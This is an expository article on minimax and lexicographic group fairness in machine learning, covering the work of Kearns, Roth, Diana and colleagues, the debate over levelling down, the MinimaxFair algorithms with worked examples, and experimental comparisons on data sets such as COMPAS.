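# Minimax and lexicographic group fairness in the work of Michael Kearns and colleagues

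## What is minimax group fairness, and why prefer it to equal error rates?

Minimax group fairness is a standard for machine learning models that make predictions about people from several groups, such as different races, sexes or age bands. A model meets the standard if it minimizes the maximum group error, meaning that no other model available to the designer has a lower error on its own worst-served group. The more familiar standard, equal-error fairness, requires every group to have the same or nearly the same error rate. Both aim to protect groups that a model serves badly, but they can favour very different models.

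Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, developed the minimax standard in two 2021 papers with Emily Diana, Wesley Gill and others. *Minimax Group Fairness*, written with Krishnaram Kenthapadi of Amazon Web Services and presented at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), gave algorithms and experiments. *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, written with Ira Globus-Harris and Saeed Sharifi-Malvajerdi for the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC), extended the standard to the second-worst group, the third-worst and so on.

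The criterion predates Diana and colleagues. Minimax solutions have a long history in scheduling and fair division, and *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) proposed one for classification, the task of assigning each case to a category. Diana and colleagues credit that paper and prove that their own algorithms converge, a guarantee the earlier work lacked. They also cover regression (predicting a quantity), overlapping groups, and limits on particular kinds of mistake, and they let the designer trade some protection of the worst-off group for lower overall error.

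### Definitions and a small example

A *group error* is a model's average loss on the members of one group, where loss measures how wrong a prediction is. In classification, the loss is usually 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, so the group error is the share of the group that the model gets wrong. The *model class* is the set of models that training can choose from, such as all linear classifiers. Ordinary training picks the model with the lowest average error over all the data, and a small group has little influence on that average. A *randomized model* is a probability distribution over the model class. The system draws one model from it for each prediction, so its group errors are expected values.

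Suppose that group A holds 80% of the people and group B 20%, and that training can choose among three models.

| Model | Error on A | Error on B | Highest group error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.140 |
| h2 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.208 |
| h3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 |

Ordinary training yields h1. The minimax choice is h2, because its highest group error is the lowest of the three. Only h3 has equal errors, but its error is higher than h2's for both groups. Randomizing among the three doesn't change these results, because every mixture has an error of at least 0.24 on B, and any mixture that includes h1 or h2 still has a higher error on B than on A.

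One model *Pareto dominates* another if it is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. *Weak* dominance drops the second condition. Here both h1 and h2 dominate h3, so even a designer who ignored the groups would do better than one who insisted on equal error rates.

Neither h1 nor h2 dominates the other. Among 1,000 people, switching from h1 to h2 prevents 12 mistakes about members of B (48 instead of 60) but causes 80 more about members of A (160 instead of 80). Minimax fairness ranks h2 above h1, and would do so even if the switch prevented only one mistake about B. A designer who finds this trade-off unacceptable can use *relaxed minimax fairness*, which minimizes overall error among the models that keep every group's error at or below a chosen limit, γ. With γ at 0.27, the best policy is to use h1 and h2 with equal probability, which gives errors of 0.15 for A, 0.27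 for B, and 0.174 overall.

### Why a minimax model is never worse for any group

The relation between h2 and h3 is no accident of the numbers. Write e(h, k) for the error of model h on group k.

1. Let q be an equal-error model, with e(q, k) = g for every group k. Its highest group error is g.
2. Let m be a minimax model from the same class. No model in the class has a lower highest group error than m, so the highest group error of m is at most g.
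3. No group's error exceeds the highest one, so e(m, k) ≤ g = e(q, k) for every group k.

So m weakly dominates q. Martinez and colleagues prove a version of this. They also show that if a policy demands equality, the designer can start from the minimax model and raise the error of each better-served group to the minimax value, and no equal-error model in the class will beat the result. In the example, deliberately getting enough answers about A wrong to raise its error from 0.20 to 0.24 equalizes the errors at 0.24, which is better for every group than h3. Martinez and colleagues leave it to policymakers to decide whether to do this. Diana and colleagues call the same procedure an "optimal algorithm" and use it to show what is wrong with the goal of equal error rates.

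If the class contains an equal-error model that no other model dominates, that model is also a minimax model, so the two standards can agree. But there is reason to expect them to disagree, which Martinez and colleagues make precise for the Brier score, the squared distance between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. With unlimited data and an unrestricted model class, each group's error is the sum of two parts. The first is the lowest error that any model could reach for that group from the available features. The second measures how far the shared model's predictions are from the ideal predictions for that group, and it is the only part that retraining can reduce. If the features carry much less information about members of B, the lowest possible error for B may be higher than A's error, and then the only way to equalize the errors is to make worse predictions for A. Better features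 could reduce B's lowest possible error, but a constraint on training can't.

The proof depends on two assumptions. Both models must come from the same class, so the proof does not cover a comparison between an equal-error model that may use group membership and a minimax model that may not. Both standards must also use the same error measure. A model that minimizes the highest overall group error may give some group a higher false positive rate than a model that equalizes false positive rates would. Minimax fairness for false positives alone is trivial, since a model that never predicts the positive category has none. If a model's group errors are only nearly equal, say within 0.02 of one another, switching to the minimax model raises no group's error by more than 0.02.

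More fundamentally, minimax fairness assumes that measured error is what matters to each group. Martinez and colleagues consider only problems in which discrimination has not distorted the labels, which is a serious restriction. If past prejudice shaped the record of who defaulted or who offended, a low error may only mean that the model reproduces that prejudice accurately. The assumption also implies that a group with an error of 0.24 has no grounds for complaint about another group's error of 0.20.

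Diana and colleagues choose examples in which that last implication is most plausible. Child-welfare agencies use models to predict which homes may put children at risk of physical or emotional harm. Most or even all of these families are disadvantaged, whatever their race, income level or neighbourhood. If an agency can equalize errors only by making more mistakes about some families and no fewer about the others, it protects fewer children without shifting any benefit from better-off families to worse-off ones. Diana and colleagues see the same problem in predictive models for medical care. Their experiments suggest that it arises in practice, since equalizing errors helped no group on a bike-rental data set and hurt every group on COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants.

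### Levelling down

Philosophers use *levelling down* to mean reaching equality by making better-served groups worse off without helping any other group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that the standard methods of algorithmic fairness tend to produce it.

Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer risk and has lower recall for Black patients than for white ones, meaning it misses a larger share of the Black patients who will develop the disease. The designers first move some uncertain Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk". The system then raises more false alarms but catches more cancers, a trade-off most people would accept. At some point, further changes of this kind would reduce accuracy too much, but a gap in recall remains. The designers can still close it by moving some uncertain white patients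 from "high risk" to "low risk". This leaves more white patients without follow-up care and doesn't help any Black patients.

Designers can level down without any ill will. Changing predictions in uncertain cases reduces accuracy least, because the model was likely to be wrong about them anyway, so a procedure that maximizes accuracy subject to equality will change them in both groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran tutorial code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that the gap closed partly because one sex's results improved and partly because the other's declined. They concede that such a decline does not prove levelling down, since it might have been necessary for the improvement. But on the Adult data set, a standard test in which models predict income, they then raised women's rate of positive predictions to the men's level without lowering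 the men's rate, though with some loss of accuracy, so the men's loss had not been necessary. Researchers who report only the size of the gap, as many do, would miss such a loss.

Their proposed remedy, a "minimum rate constraint", is closely related to relaxed minimax fairness. It requires every group to reach a minimum level of, for example, recall, so lowering recall for a better-served group does not help satisfy it. They do not object to every loss. In the three-model example, moving from h1 to h2 makes A worse off but helps B, so it is not levelling down, whereas moving from h2 to h3 helps no group.

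The philosopher Derek Parfit named the objection. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1991) considered the view that inequality is bad in itself. If some people can see and others are blind, this view implies that it would be in one way better if the sighted lost their sight too, even though the blind would gain nothing. Most egalitarians also value things besides equality, so they can condemn the blinding on balance, but Parfit's objection was that it would not be good in any way. He thought the objection was forceful but not decisive, and he repeated this judgment in *Another Defence of the Priority View* (Parfit, 2012). The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that a world in which everyone is blind is better in one respect, though he would not blind anyone.

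An egalitarian like Temkin, who also cares about accuracy, can agree that h2 is better than h3. The dominance proof therefore counts against treating equality as a hard constraint, with absolute precedence over accuracy, but counts much less against treating it as one value among several. Mittelstadt and colleagues suspect that few designers would defend the hard constraint if asked. They call the field's position "strict egalitarianism by default", adopted because a gap is easy to measure.

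Parfit's alternative was the Priority View, which holds that benefits matter more the worse off the recipients are. He observed that mountaineers who are higher up find it harder to breathe, but not because other people are lower down. Similarly, a prioritarian considers how badly off someone is and ignores the distance to others. Minimax fairness resembles an extreme form of this view, because it gives absolute priority to the worst-served group.

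Minimax fairness resembles John Rawls's difference principle, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* summarizes it, requires economic inequalities to benefit the least advantaged members of society as much as possible. The resemblance gives minimax fairness only limited support. Parfit notes that Rawls meant his principle for the basic structure of society, and only alongside equal liberty and equality of opportunity. Minimax fairness is applied to much narrower things, such as risk scores. Its "worst-off" group is also the one about which the model errs most, which is often, but need not be, the poorest or most oppressed group.

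Rawls's argument has a weakness that also applies to minimax fairness. He asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their place in society, and held that they would guard against the worst place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, this reasoning is inconclusive when a rival scheme guarantees everyone an adequate minimum and then pursues the general good. Relaxed minimax fairness is such a scheme, applied to errors. Someone who would accept an error of 0.27 in group B might reasonably prefer it to the strict version.

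### The case for equality

The most direct reply to these arguments is that a group may also care how its error compares with that of other groups, since claims of justice can be comparative. Parfit allowed that if some people receive a good, fairness may require that all receive it. Matthias Kuppler and colleagues, whom Mittelstadt and colleagues quote as opponents, see no obvious reason why some people should deserve a higher chance of a wrong prediction than others.

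The comparison between groups matters in practice when people compete for the same goods. Suppose that a bank has money for a fixed number of loans, and that its model recognizes reliable borrowers much better in A than in B. Creditworthy members of B can then lose loans because the model is more accurate about A. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that removing an entrenched advantage can be justified when the goods are scarce. They reject the idea for cancer screening, where a correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing from another. The comparative reply looks weaker when people aren't competing. As Parfit pointed out, one can believe that the worse off have a claim to rise to the level of others without believing that they have a claim to see others sink.

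A gap in error rates may also send a signal. A hospital that knowingly uses a system that misses more cancers in Black patients can appear to care less about them, and explaining that the model class contained nothing better will not repair the insult. But levelling down sends signals too. When Jackson, Mississippi, was ordered to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). The closure left Black and white residents equally without public pools, and Mittelstadt and colleagues cite it as a case in which equal treatment deepened a stigma.

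They also give an example in favour of levelling down. During a legal fight over same-sex marriage, Benton County in Oregon suspended marriage licences for all couples until the dispute was settled, and gay and lesbian residents took this as a gesture of support. A developer might similarly hold back a model's accuracy for a favoured group until the model worked acceptably for everyone. This is perhaps the best defence of levelling down, but it supports it only as a temporary tactic for bringing the lower group up.

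The legal reply may weigh more with companies. Discrimination law forbids treating one group less favourably than another, and a defendant whose model has unequal errors cannot answer that charge merely by proving that every equal-error model would have been worse for everyone. US courts have also repeatedly accepted levelling down as a remedy. In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), a dispute over spousal benefits under Social Security, the Supreme Court held that withdrawing the benefit from the favoured sex could remedy the injury of unequal treatment. A cautious firm could therefore have a reason to deploy h3 even though h2 is better for both groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe EU law, which puts more weight on people's real opportunities, as less accepting of levelling down. However, none of these cases concerned a model's error rates, so applying them to the choice between h2 and h3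 is an inference.

### Why one model for everyone?

Training a separate model for each group avoids the conflict between them. In the example, the designer could use h1 for A and h2 for B. The errors would be 0.10 and 0.24, so A would be far better off than under h2 alone and B would lose nothing. Separate models automatically satisfy the minimax standard, because each group gets the model in the class with the lowest error for that group. The 80 extra mistakes about members of A result from using a single model.

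Diana and colleagues give several reasons for accepting the drawbacks of a shared model instead of training a separate one for each group. Separate models require groups that do not overlap, but people belong to a race, a sex and an age band at once, so it is unclear which of three models to use for a given applicant. One could train a model for every combination, but two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands already make 40 combinations, some with very few people in the data. A shared model can use what it learns from related groups to make up for a small sample from one group.

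The other reason is legal. Applying separate models requires knowing each person's group at prediction time, and the law may forbid using that information in fields such as credit and insurance. Mittelstadt and colleagues' method for leveling groups up has the same drawback, since it sets a separate threshold for each group. Minimax training needs group labels only to compare group errors on the training data, so the finished model can make predictions without them.

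Where the law permits group membership as an input, Martinez and colleagues recommend adding it to the features of the shared model. If the model class is rich enough, this amounts to training a separate model for each group, except that data from one group can still improve predictions for another where their best predictions agree. Diana and colleagues also included group labels in the features of every data set in their minimax paper's experiments. Those experiments therefore do not show how much protection a lender could achieve if it had to leave the labels out.

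## How do the minimax algorithms work, and what did the experiments show?

A designer can find the minimax choice among three models by reading a table, but a class such as all linear classifiers contains infinitely many models, so the designer needs a way to search it. Diana and colleagues repeat ordinary training many times, changing how much each group counts after every run. Their method works with any program that can train a model on weighted data.

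### MinimaxFair

Their first algorithm, MinimaxFair, is a game between two imaginary players. A *regulator* assigns a weight to each group, and a *learner* answers with the model that has the lowest weighted average of the group errors. The regulator tries to make that average high. Each round has two steps:

1. The learner trains the best model for the current weights. In the first round each group's weight is its share of the data, so this is ordinary training.
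2. The regulator measures the model's error on each group and multiplies the group's weight by exp(η × group error), where the step size η is a small positive number. Groups with higher errors gain weight relative to the others.

The output is a randomized model that draws one of the models from all the rounds, each with equal probability.

In the three-model example, the weights start at 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The learner plays h1 as long as B's weight is less than 5/3 of A's. Because h1's error is 0.20 higher on B than on A, each round of h1 with η = 0.0745 raises the ratio of B's weight to A's by about 1.5%. Over 1,000 rounds, the learner plays h1 for the first 128 and h2 for the other 872. B's error under the mixture is 0.128 × 0.30 + 0.872 × 0.24, or about 0.248, which exceeds the optimum of 0.24 only because of the early rounds of h1.

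In this example, the last model, h2, is the minimax choice on its own, but this won't always happen. Suppose one model has errors of 0.10 on A and 0.30 on B, and another has errors of 0.30 on A and 0.10 on B. The learner then keeps switching between them. Each model has a highest group error of 0.30, and only an equal mixture of the two brings the error on both groups to 0.20.

### Why the mixture approaches the optimum

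The regulator's rule is a form of *no-regret learning*. Over many rounds, the regulator's average score comes close to what it would have scored by putting all its weight on the best single group in hindsight. The shortfall is its average *regret*. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire showed in 1996 that when a no-regret player faces an opponent who always responds optimally, their play leads to an approximate solution of the game. To apply this result to MinimaxFair, let v be the lowest value that any randomized model can achieve for the highest group error, and treat the weights as shares that add up to 1.

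1. A minimax model has an error of at most v on every group, so its weighted average error is at most v whatever the weights are. The learner's model is at least as good for the current weights, so its weighted error is also at most v.
2. The regulator's average score over all rounds is therefore at most v.
3. If the regulator's average regret is at most ε, no group's error, averaged over the rounds, exceeds v + ε.
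4. A group's average error over the rounds is exactly its error under the final mixture.

Diana and colleagues prove that ln K / (2ε²) rounds are enough for K groups. For four groups and ε = 0.01, that is about 6,900 rounds, each of which requires training a model from scratch. With 40 groups, the bound rises only to about 18,400, but halving ε quadruples the number of rounds. The formula holds for equal starting weights, whereas MinimaxFair starts from the groups' shares of the data. For a group with 1% of the data, ln 100 replaces ln 4, and the bound becomes about 23,000 rounds with a suitably adjusted step size.

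The published proof contains a misprint that could mislead anyone who implements it. It gives the step size as 8 ln K / T, where T is the number of rounds, as does an earlier version of the paper, *Convergent Algorithms for (Relaxed) Minimax Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020). The standard choice is the square root of that quantity, √(8 ln K / T), which *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates from a textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi. For a constant step size η, total regret is at most ln K / η + ηT / 8, a general bound discussed in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010). The standard step size therefore keeps average regret to at most √(ln K / (2T)), as required for the theorem, while the misprinted one gives a bound on average regret that never falls below 1/8.

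With 1,000 rounds, the printed step size in the three-model example would be about 0.0055. The weights would then move so slowly that the learner would play h1 in every round, leaving B's error at 0.30. More rounds would not help, because the step size shrinks in proportion as rounds are added. The theorem still holds, and the paper's pseudocode uses an adaptive step size, roughly 1/√t in round t according to the text.

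### The oracle assumption

The proof assumes that the learner finds the best model in every round. Computer scientists call such an assumed subroutine an *oracle*, and MinimaxFair is *oracle-efficient* because it calls the oracle only once per round. The theorem shows that minimax fairness is not much harder than ordinary weighted training, but it does not provide a way around the difficulty when ordinary training is intractable.

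The assumption holds for linear regression with squared error, since standard software solves the weighted problem exactly. It fails for classification because no known efficient method exactly minimizes the number of mistakes. Developers therefore minimize a smoother substitute such as log loss, which penalizes a model for assigning a low probability to the true answer. With logistic regression, MinimaxFair provably minimizes the highest group log loss, but the error rates people care about may behave differently. Diana and colleagues call the algorithm a "principled heuristic" in such settings. The released code, Amazon Science's *MinimaxFair*, also supports neural networks, for which even the substitute problem may have no exact solver.

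In *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2022) ran MinimaxFair on COMPAS with logistic regression and four racial groups. African-American defendants had the highest log loss, at 0.620, but Caucasian defendants had the highest error rate, at 0.329 against 0.328. On the same data, the algorithm of Martinez and colleagues had a slightly lower maximum log loss but a higher maximum error rate, 0.337. These differences are small, but they show that both the worst-served group and the better model can depend on whether one uses log loss or error rate.

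Abernethy and colleagues also object to the randomized output, which can be hard to defend when the decisions strongly affect people. Two defendants with identical records could receive different predictions because the system drew different models. The objection is weaker when the loss is convex in the model's parameters, as squared error is for linear regression. Averaging the models' parameters then gives a single model whose loss on each group is no higher than the mixture's.

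Their own method updates one set of parameters in small steps, using data from whichever group is currently worst off, instead of retraining from scratch. On a data set of 1,885 people's drug use, it reached similar losses after examining far fewer data points. Later work pursues the minimax objective with other algorithms. *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Shen and Kılınç-Karzan, 2026) develops solvers for convex problems whose final model converges without averaging, and tests them on minimax fairness with synthetic data. *M²FGB* (2025) adapts the objective to gradient boosting, which builds a model by adding many simple ones in sequence.

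### MinimaxFairRelaxed

The second algorithm handles relaxed minimax fairness, which limits every group's error to at most γ. The regulator now starts with no extra weight on any group. After each round, it adds η × (group error − γ) to each group's extra weight and replaces any negative result with zero. The extra weight therefore rises for groups above the limit and falls toward zero for groups below it. The learner minimizes the overall error plus the sum of the group errors, each multiplied by that group's extra weight.

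In the three-model example with γ = 0.27 and the proof's step size of 1/√t, group A never exceeds the limit, so only B's extra weight changes. The learner switches from h1 to h2 once that weight reaches about 1.13, after about 385 rounds. It then alternates between the two, because h1 raises the weight and h2 lowers it. After 10,000 rounds, B's error is about 0.271, just above the limit. The guarantee allows this because overall error and every group limit may each be off by up to ε.

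That guarantee takes many more rounds than MinimaxFair's. The bound is (1/ε² + 2K)² / (4ε²) rounds, which for four groups and ε = 0.1 is about 290,000, compared with 70 for MinimaxFair. With ε = 0.01 it is about 250 billion, too many for the bound to be useful in deciding when to stop. The bound is so large partly because the proof must allow the regulator's extra weights to grow as large as 1/ε to penalize small violations. The algorithm may converge much sooner than these upper bounds.

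Diana and colleagues first run MinimaxFair to find the lowest feasible γ, then try values between that and the highest group error of the ordinary model, which gives a curve of overall error against highest group error. On the Communities and Crime data, the curve falls and flattens as γ rises, so overall error drops most per unit of γ when strict minimax fairness is first relaxed. The bank marketing data show a similar curve in log loss and, roughly, in error rates.

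### False positives and false negatives

The relaxed version is also the useful one when only one kind of mistake matters. The exact minimax problem is trivial for false positives, as noted earlier, and for false negatives, which a model can avoid by always predicting reoffending. Limiting false positives while minimizing overall error is not trivial, and MinimaxFairRelaxed needs only one change to do it. The algorithm must give a group's extra weight only to members whose true label is negative.

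On COMPAS, the model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 0.37 in its worst group. Forcing that rate to zero raised overall error to 0.44, while limiting it to 0.05 gave an overall error of 0.39. Diana and colleagues present the 0.05 limit as an attractive compromise, since a false positive can contribute to someone's wrongful detention. However, an error of 0.44 with no false positives suggests that about 44% of the people in the data reoffended. If so, a model with an overall error of 0.39 and false positive rates of at most 0.05 must miss roughly four-fifths of them, which may be acceptable for some uses of the prediction but not others.

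### From training data to new people

The results so far concern errors on the training data. Diana and colleagues also bound the difference between a group's training error and its true error, which is its error on new people from the same population. The bound is a constant times √((log(1/δ) + d log n) / n), where n is the number of people from that group in the data, δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and d is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible the model class is. To cover all K groups at once, K/δ replaces 1/δ. The bound holds for every model in the class simultaneously, so it applies however heavily the regulator weighted a group.

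The size of the smallest group therefore limits the guarantee for the highest group error. Even in a data set of a million people, the guarantee is weak if one group has only 50 members, and quadrupling that group's sample would only roughly halve the uncertainty. Giving those 50 people extra weight makes their errors count more in training but adds no information about others like them.

### The experiments

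Diana and colleagues used five data sets in the published paper.

| Data set | Records | Groups | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,594 US communities | Largest racial group | Violent crime rate |
| Bike | 8,760 hours of rentals in Seoul | Season | Number of rentals |
| COMPAS | 4,904 defendants | Race and sex | Reoffending within two years |
| Marketing | 45,211 records from a Portuguese bank | Job | Subscribing to a term deposit |
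| Internet Traffic | 50,790 network connections | Protocol type | Attack or legitimate connection |

On the Communities and Crime dataset, ordinary linear regression had the highest error on communities with a Black plurality. MinimaxFair gradually increased their weight, which lowered the highest group mean squared error to slightly under 0.02 but raised the overall error. Three groups ended with nearly equal errors, while communities with a white plurality had a slightly lower one.

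Ties for the highest error are common. If one group alone has the highest error, mixing in a little of a model with lower error on that group will usually lower the maximum, until the group's error equals that of a second group. The exception, which Abernethy and colleagues point out, is a group that already has the lowest error any model in the class can achieve for it, as group B does under h2.

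The comparisons with equal-error training matter more to the case against equality, but a technical obstacle limited them. The equal-error method, which Alekh Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2018, is also a game between a learner and a regulator. Unlike a minimax regulator, which only penalizes errors, an equal-error regulator must sometimes reward them, because one way to close a gap is to make more mistakes about the better-served group. In the three-model example, the learner will not choose h3, the only equal-error model, unless A's weight is at most −1.5 and B's is at least 2.5.

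In linear regression, if a person's squared error has a negative weight, a less accurate prediction for that person can improve the weighted objective, and the problem may have no best solution. Diana and colleagues could compare the two methods on the Bike data only because the weights happened to stay positive there. The solutions differed only in that equalizing raised the errors for Winter and Autumn to the level of the worst seasons, and it improved nothing. This is pure levelling down, although a poor forecast of autumn bicycle rentals doesn't harm anyone in the way that a wrong risk score harms a defendant.

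For COMPAS, they used a *paired regression classifier* with both methods. It fits one linear regression to the cost of labelling each person 0 and another to the cost of labelling each person 1, then chooses the label with the lower predicted cost. It also works when costs are negative. Group errors ranged from about 0.295 to about 0.325 under MinimaxFair and from 0.38 to 0.39 under equal-error training, so even the worst-served group under the minimax model had a lower error than any group under equal-error training.

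A gap that large may be due as much to the equal-error solver as to the equality requirement. Diana and colleagues write that the errors could only be equalized by a model that was worse for every group, but their evidence is that a heuristic classifier found nothing better. Their claim is open to doubt because group labels were among the features. A linear classifier can therefore shift its threshold for one race without changing its predictions about anyone else. Starting from the minimax model, a designer could use such shifts to raise the error of every other race to match the race with the highest error, without making that race worse off. Equalizing across the sexes at the same time is harder, since a shift for one race also changes the errors for men and women. That difficulty may explain part of the gap, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from the solver's failings.

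A stronger equal-error baseline was possible. In classification, rewarding a mistake is the same as penalizing a correct answer, so a developer can make a negative weight positive by flipping the person's label, and then use logistic regression. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) ran the method of Agarwal and colleagues with logistic regression, and *BiMi Sheets* (2025) describes a variant as compatible with any learner that produces 0-1 predictions. Both papers concern other fairness constraints, but the flipping argument also applies to equal overall error. The minimax result looks sounder, since its 0.325 is close to the highest error of 0.329 that Abernethy and colleagues obtained with logistic regression, though they used only the racial groups.

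Both comparisons measured errors on the training data, which is reasonable for testing whether an algorithm solves its optimization problem but does not show that the advantage carries over to new defendants. Diana and colleagues tested generalization separately, on Bike and Internet Traffic, holding back 25% of each data set. On Bike, training and test errors were nearly identical for all four seasons. On Internet Traffic, the highest group error rose from 0.0022 in training to 0.0029 in testing, a tiny absolute difference but an increase of about a third, and the worst-served group changed from one protocol to another. Neither data set has small groups of people with much at stake, which is where the generalization bound gives most reason to worry.

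Abernethy and colleagues ran a more relevant test on 101,766 hospital records of diabetes patients in five age groups. They predicted readmission and split the records equally among training, validation and testing. MinimaxFair's highest group error rose only from 0.363 in training to 0.365 in testing. However, its model had higher log loss than the model from Martinez and colleagues' algorithm for all five age groups, on both training and test data. The proof that MinimaxFair converges assumes enough rounds and an exact learner, and this run evidently stopped short of the optimum.

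## What does lexicographic fairness add, and why is it hard to define?

Minimax fairness restricts only the highest group error. With three or more groups, many models can tie for the lowest maximum error but have very different errors on the remaining groups. Suppose group A contains 80% of the people, groups B and C contain 10% each, and there are three models to choose from.

| Model | Error on A | Error on B | Error on C | Overall error |
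|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.138 |
| m2 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.170 |
| m3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 |

All three are minimax models, because no mixture of them brings the error on C below 0.30. Even m3 qualifies, although it is worse than m2 for A and B and no better for C, so the minimax standard alone does not rule out levelling down. The minimax paper broke such ties by overall accuracy, which selects m1. In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana and colleagues ask why a designer who puts the worst-off group first should stop after minimizing the error of only one group. Their standard selects m2, because it has the lowest error on B, the second-worst group.

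### The definition

Lexicographic fairness, or *lexifairness*, repeats the minimax step down the list of groups:

1. Find the lowest value that any model in the class can achieve for the highest group error, and keep only the models that achieve it.
2. Among those models, find the lowest second-highest group error, and again keep only the models that achieve it.
3. Continue with the third-highest error, and so on to the end of the list.

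"Second-highest" refers to a place in the ranking, and the group in that place may differ between models. A designer can also stop after a chosen number of levels, and stopping after one gives minimax fairness.

No model in the class can Pareto dominate a lexifair one. A dominating model would have an error at least as low at every place in the ranking and a lower one somewhere, so the procedure would have preferred it at the first place where the two differ. *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection* (Henzinger, Peale and colleagues, 2022) proves that a model is lexifair exactly when any alternative that does better at some place in the ranking does worse at a place closer to the worst-off end. This description is easier to explain to the people affected.

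At each level, lexicographic fairness gives the worse-off group the same absolute priority that minimax fairness gives the worst-off group. Among 1,000 people, moving from m1 to m2 prevents 8 mistakes about members of B and causes 40 more about members of A. Anyone who doubts such a trade when it helps the worst-off group has more reason to doubt it here, since B is not the worst-off group.

Engineers had long used the same ordering to share bandwidth in computer networks. Diana and colleagues believe they were the first to apply it to learning problems. Lexicographic fairness is hard to define there because the designer must estimate the quantities being ranked.

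### How a small tolerance changes the answer

No algorithm finds the lowest possible maximum error exactly. Solvers stop early, and the training data are only a sample. An obvious definition of *approximate* lexifairness would therefore ask that each error in the ranking be within some small α of its value in the exact solution. Diana and colleagues reject this definition because of an example with three groups and two models, here called P and Q. With α = 0.01, the models and two of their mixtures have these errors:

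| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P always | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| P 95%, Q 5% | 0.501 | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| P 50%, Q 50% | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Q always | 0.52 | 0 | 0.50 |

Group 1 always has the highest error, and any use of Q raises that error above 0.50. The first step of the exact procedure therefore eliminates everything except P, so the later steps have no effect.

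Suppose that an algorithm overestimates the lowest achievable maximum by 0.01 and so accepts any model whose highest error is at most 0.51. The first step therefore allows mixtures with up to 50% of Q. The second step minimizes the second-highest error by using as much of Q as the limit allows, which gives the half-and-half mixture. A mistake of 0.01 about group 1 thus raises group 3's error from 0 to 0.25. The obvious definition would have allowed group 3 an error of at most 0.01.

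The mixture isn't clearly less fair than P. It makes one more mistake per 100 people in group 1 and halves group 2's error, although it greatly increases group 3's. Many people would prefer it. The example is a stronger objection to using the exact solution as the standard than to the mixture itself.

### A yardstick that moves

Diana and colleagues adopt a definition in which later targets depend on earlier tolerances. At each level, a tolerance of up to α determines which models remain, and the next target is the best value among them. A model is approximately lexifair if, for *some* choice of tolerances, it meets every target to within that level's tolerance plus a further α.

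With a tolerance of 0.01 at the first level and zero afterwards, the half-and-half mixture passes. The models that remain after the first level use Q at most half the time. The lowest second-highest error among them is 0.25, and only the mixture achieves it, so the target for group 3 is the mixture's own error of 0.25. P also passes, with every tolerance set to zero. Every mixture between P and the half-and-half mixture passes too.

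The definition thus accepts the models at both ends of the jump. This makes the label less informative, because two models can both be approximately lexifair at α = 0.01 even though one never errs on group 3 and the other errs on it a quarter of the time. A designer who cares about the difference has to compare their group errors.

### Why the algorithms limit sums of errors

A second difficulty is computational. The no-regret methods behind MinimaxFair produce an average of many models, so they require *convex* constraints, meaning that any mixture of models that satisfy the constraint also satisfies it. A limit on the highest group error is convex, but a limit on the second-highest error is not. For example, if two models have errors (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) on two groups, each has a second-highest error of 0, but mixing them equally gives errors of (0.25, 0.25), which raises the second-highest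 error to 0.25.

Diana and colleagues replace the limit on the second-highest error with a limit on the sum of the errors for every pair of groups, the limit on the third-highest error with a limit on the sum for every trio, and so on. Sums avoid the problem with mixtures, because the sum for a mixture is the weighted average of the sums for its parts. Limiting sums also gives the right answer, because the pair with the largest sum consists of the two groups with the highest errors. Once the first level has fixed the highest error, lowering that sum requires lowering the second-highest error. The same reasoning applies at every later level.

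The two formulations agree exactly when the tolerance is zero. For positive tolerances, Diana and colleagues do not know how they relate, and their algorithms guarantee the version with sums.

The number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of groups. Ten groups have 1,023 non-empty subsets, each with its own limit, and twenty groups have more than a million. Checking every subset is unnecessary, because the subset of any given size with the largest total error consists of the groups with the highest errors. For ten groups, it is enough to sort the errors from highest to lowest and compare the ten running totals with their limits.

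### The algorithms

Both algorithms play a new game at each level and carry forward the limits found at earlier levels. An *auditor* plays the regulator's role. Unlike in MinimaxFair, the learner adjusts gradually, while the auditor finds the most violated limit by sorting and puts its whole penalty on the groups that limit covers. The learner also keeps a running guess at the lowest achievable limit for the current level.

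For regression, the learner uses gradient descent, which changes the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the penalized errors. The algorithm outputs a single model whose parameters are the average over all rounds. The auditor's weights are never negative, which keeps the problem convex and avoids the obstacle that limited the equal-error comparisons in linear regression. The algorithm therefore runs in polynomial time even in the worst case, without needing an oracle.

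Classification requires an oracle and more elaborate randomization. The learner adds up the penalties that the auditor has imposed so far, adds random noise, and uses the oracle to find the classifier with the lowest total penalty. This method, *Follow the Perturbed Leader*, is another form of no-regret learning. It yields a probability distribution too large to write down, so in every round the learner approximates it by drawing many noise samples and calling the oracle once for each. The output is again a randomized model.

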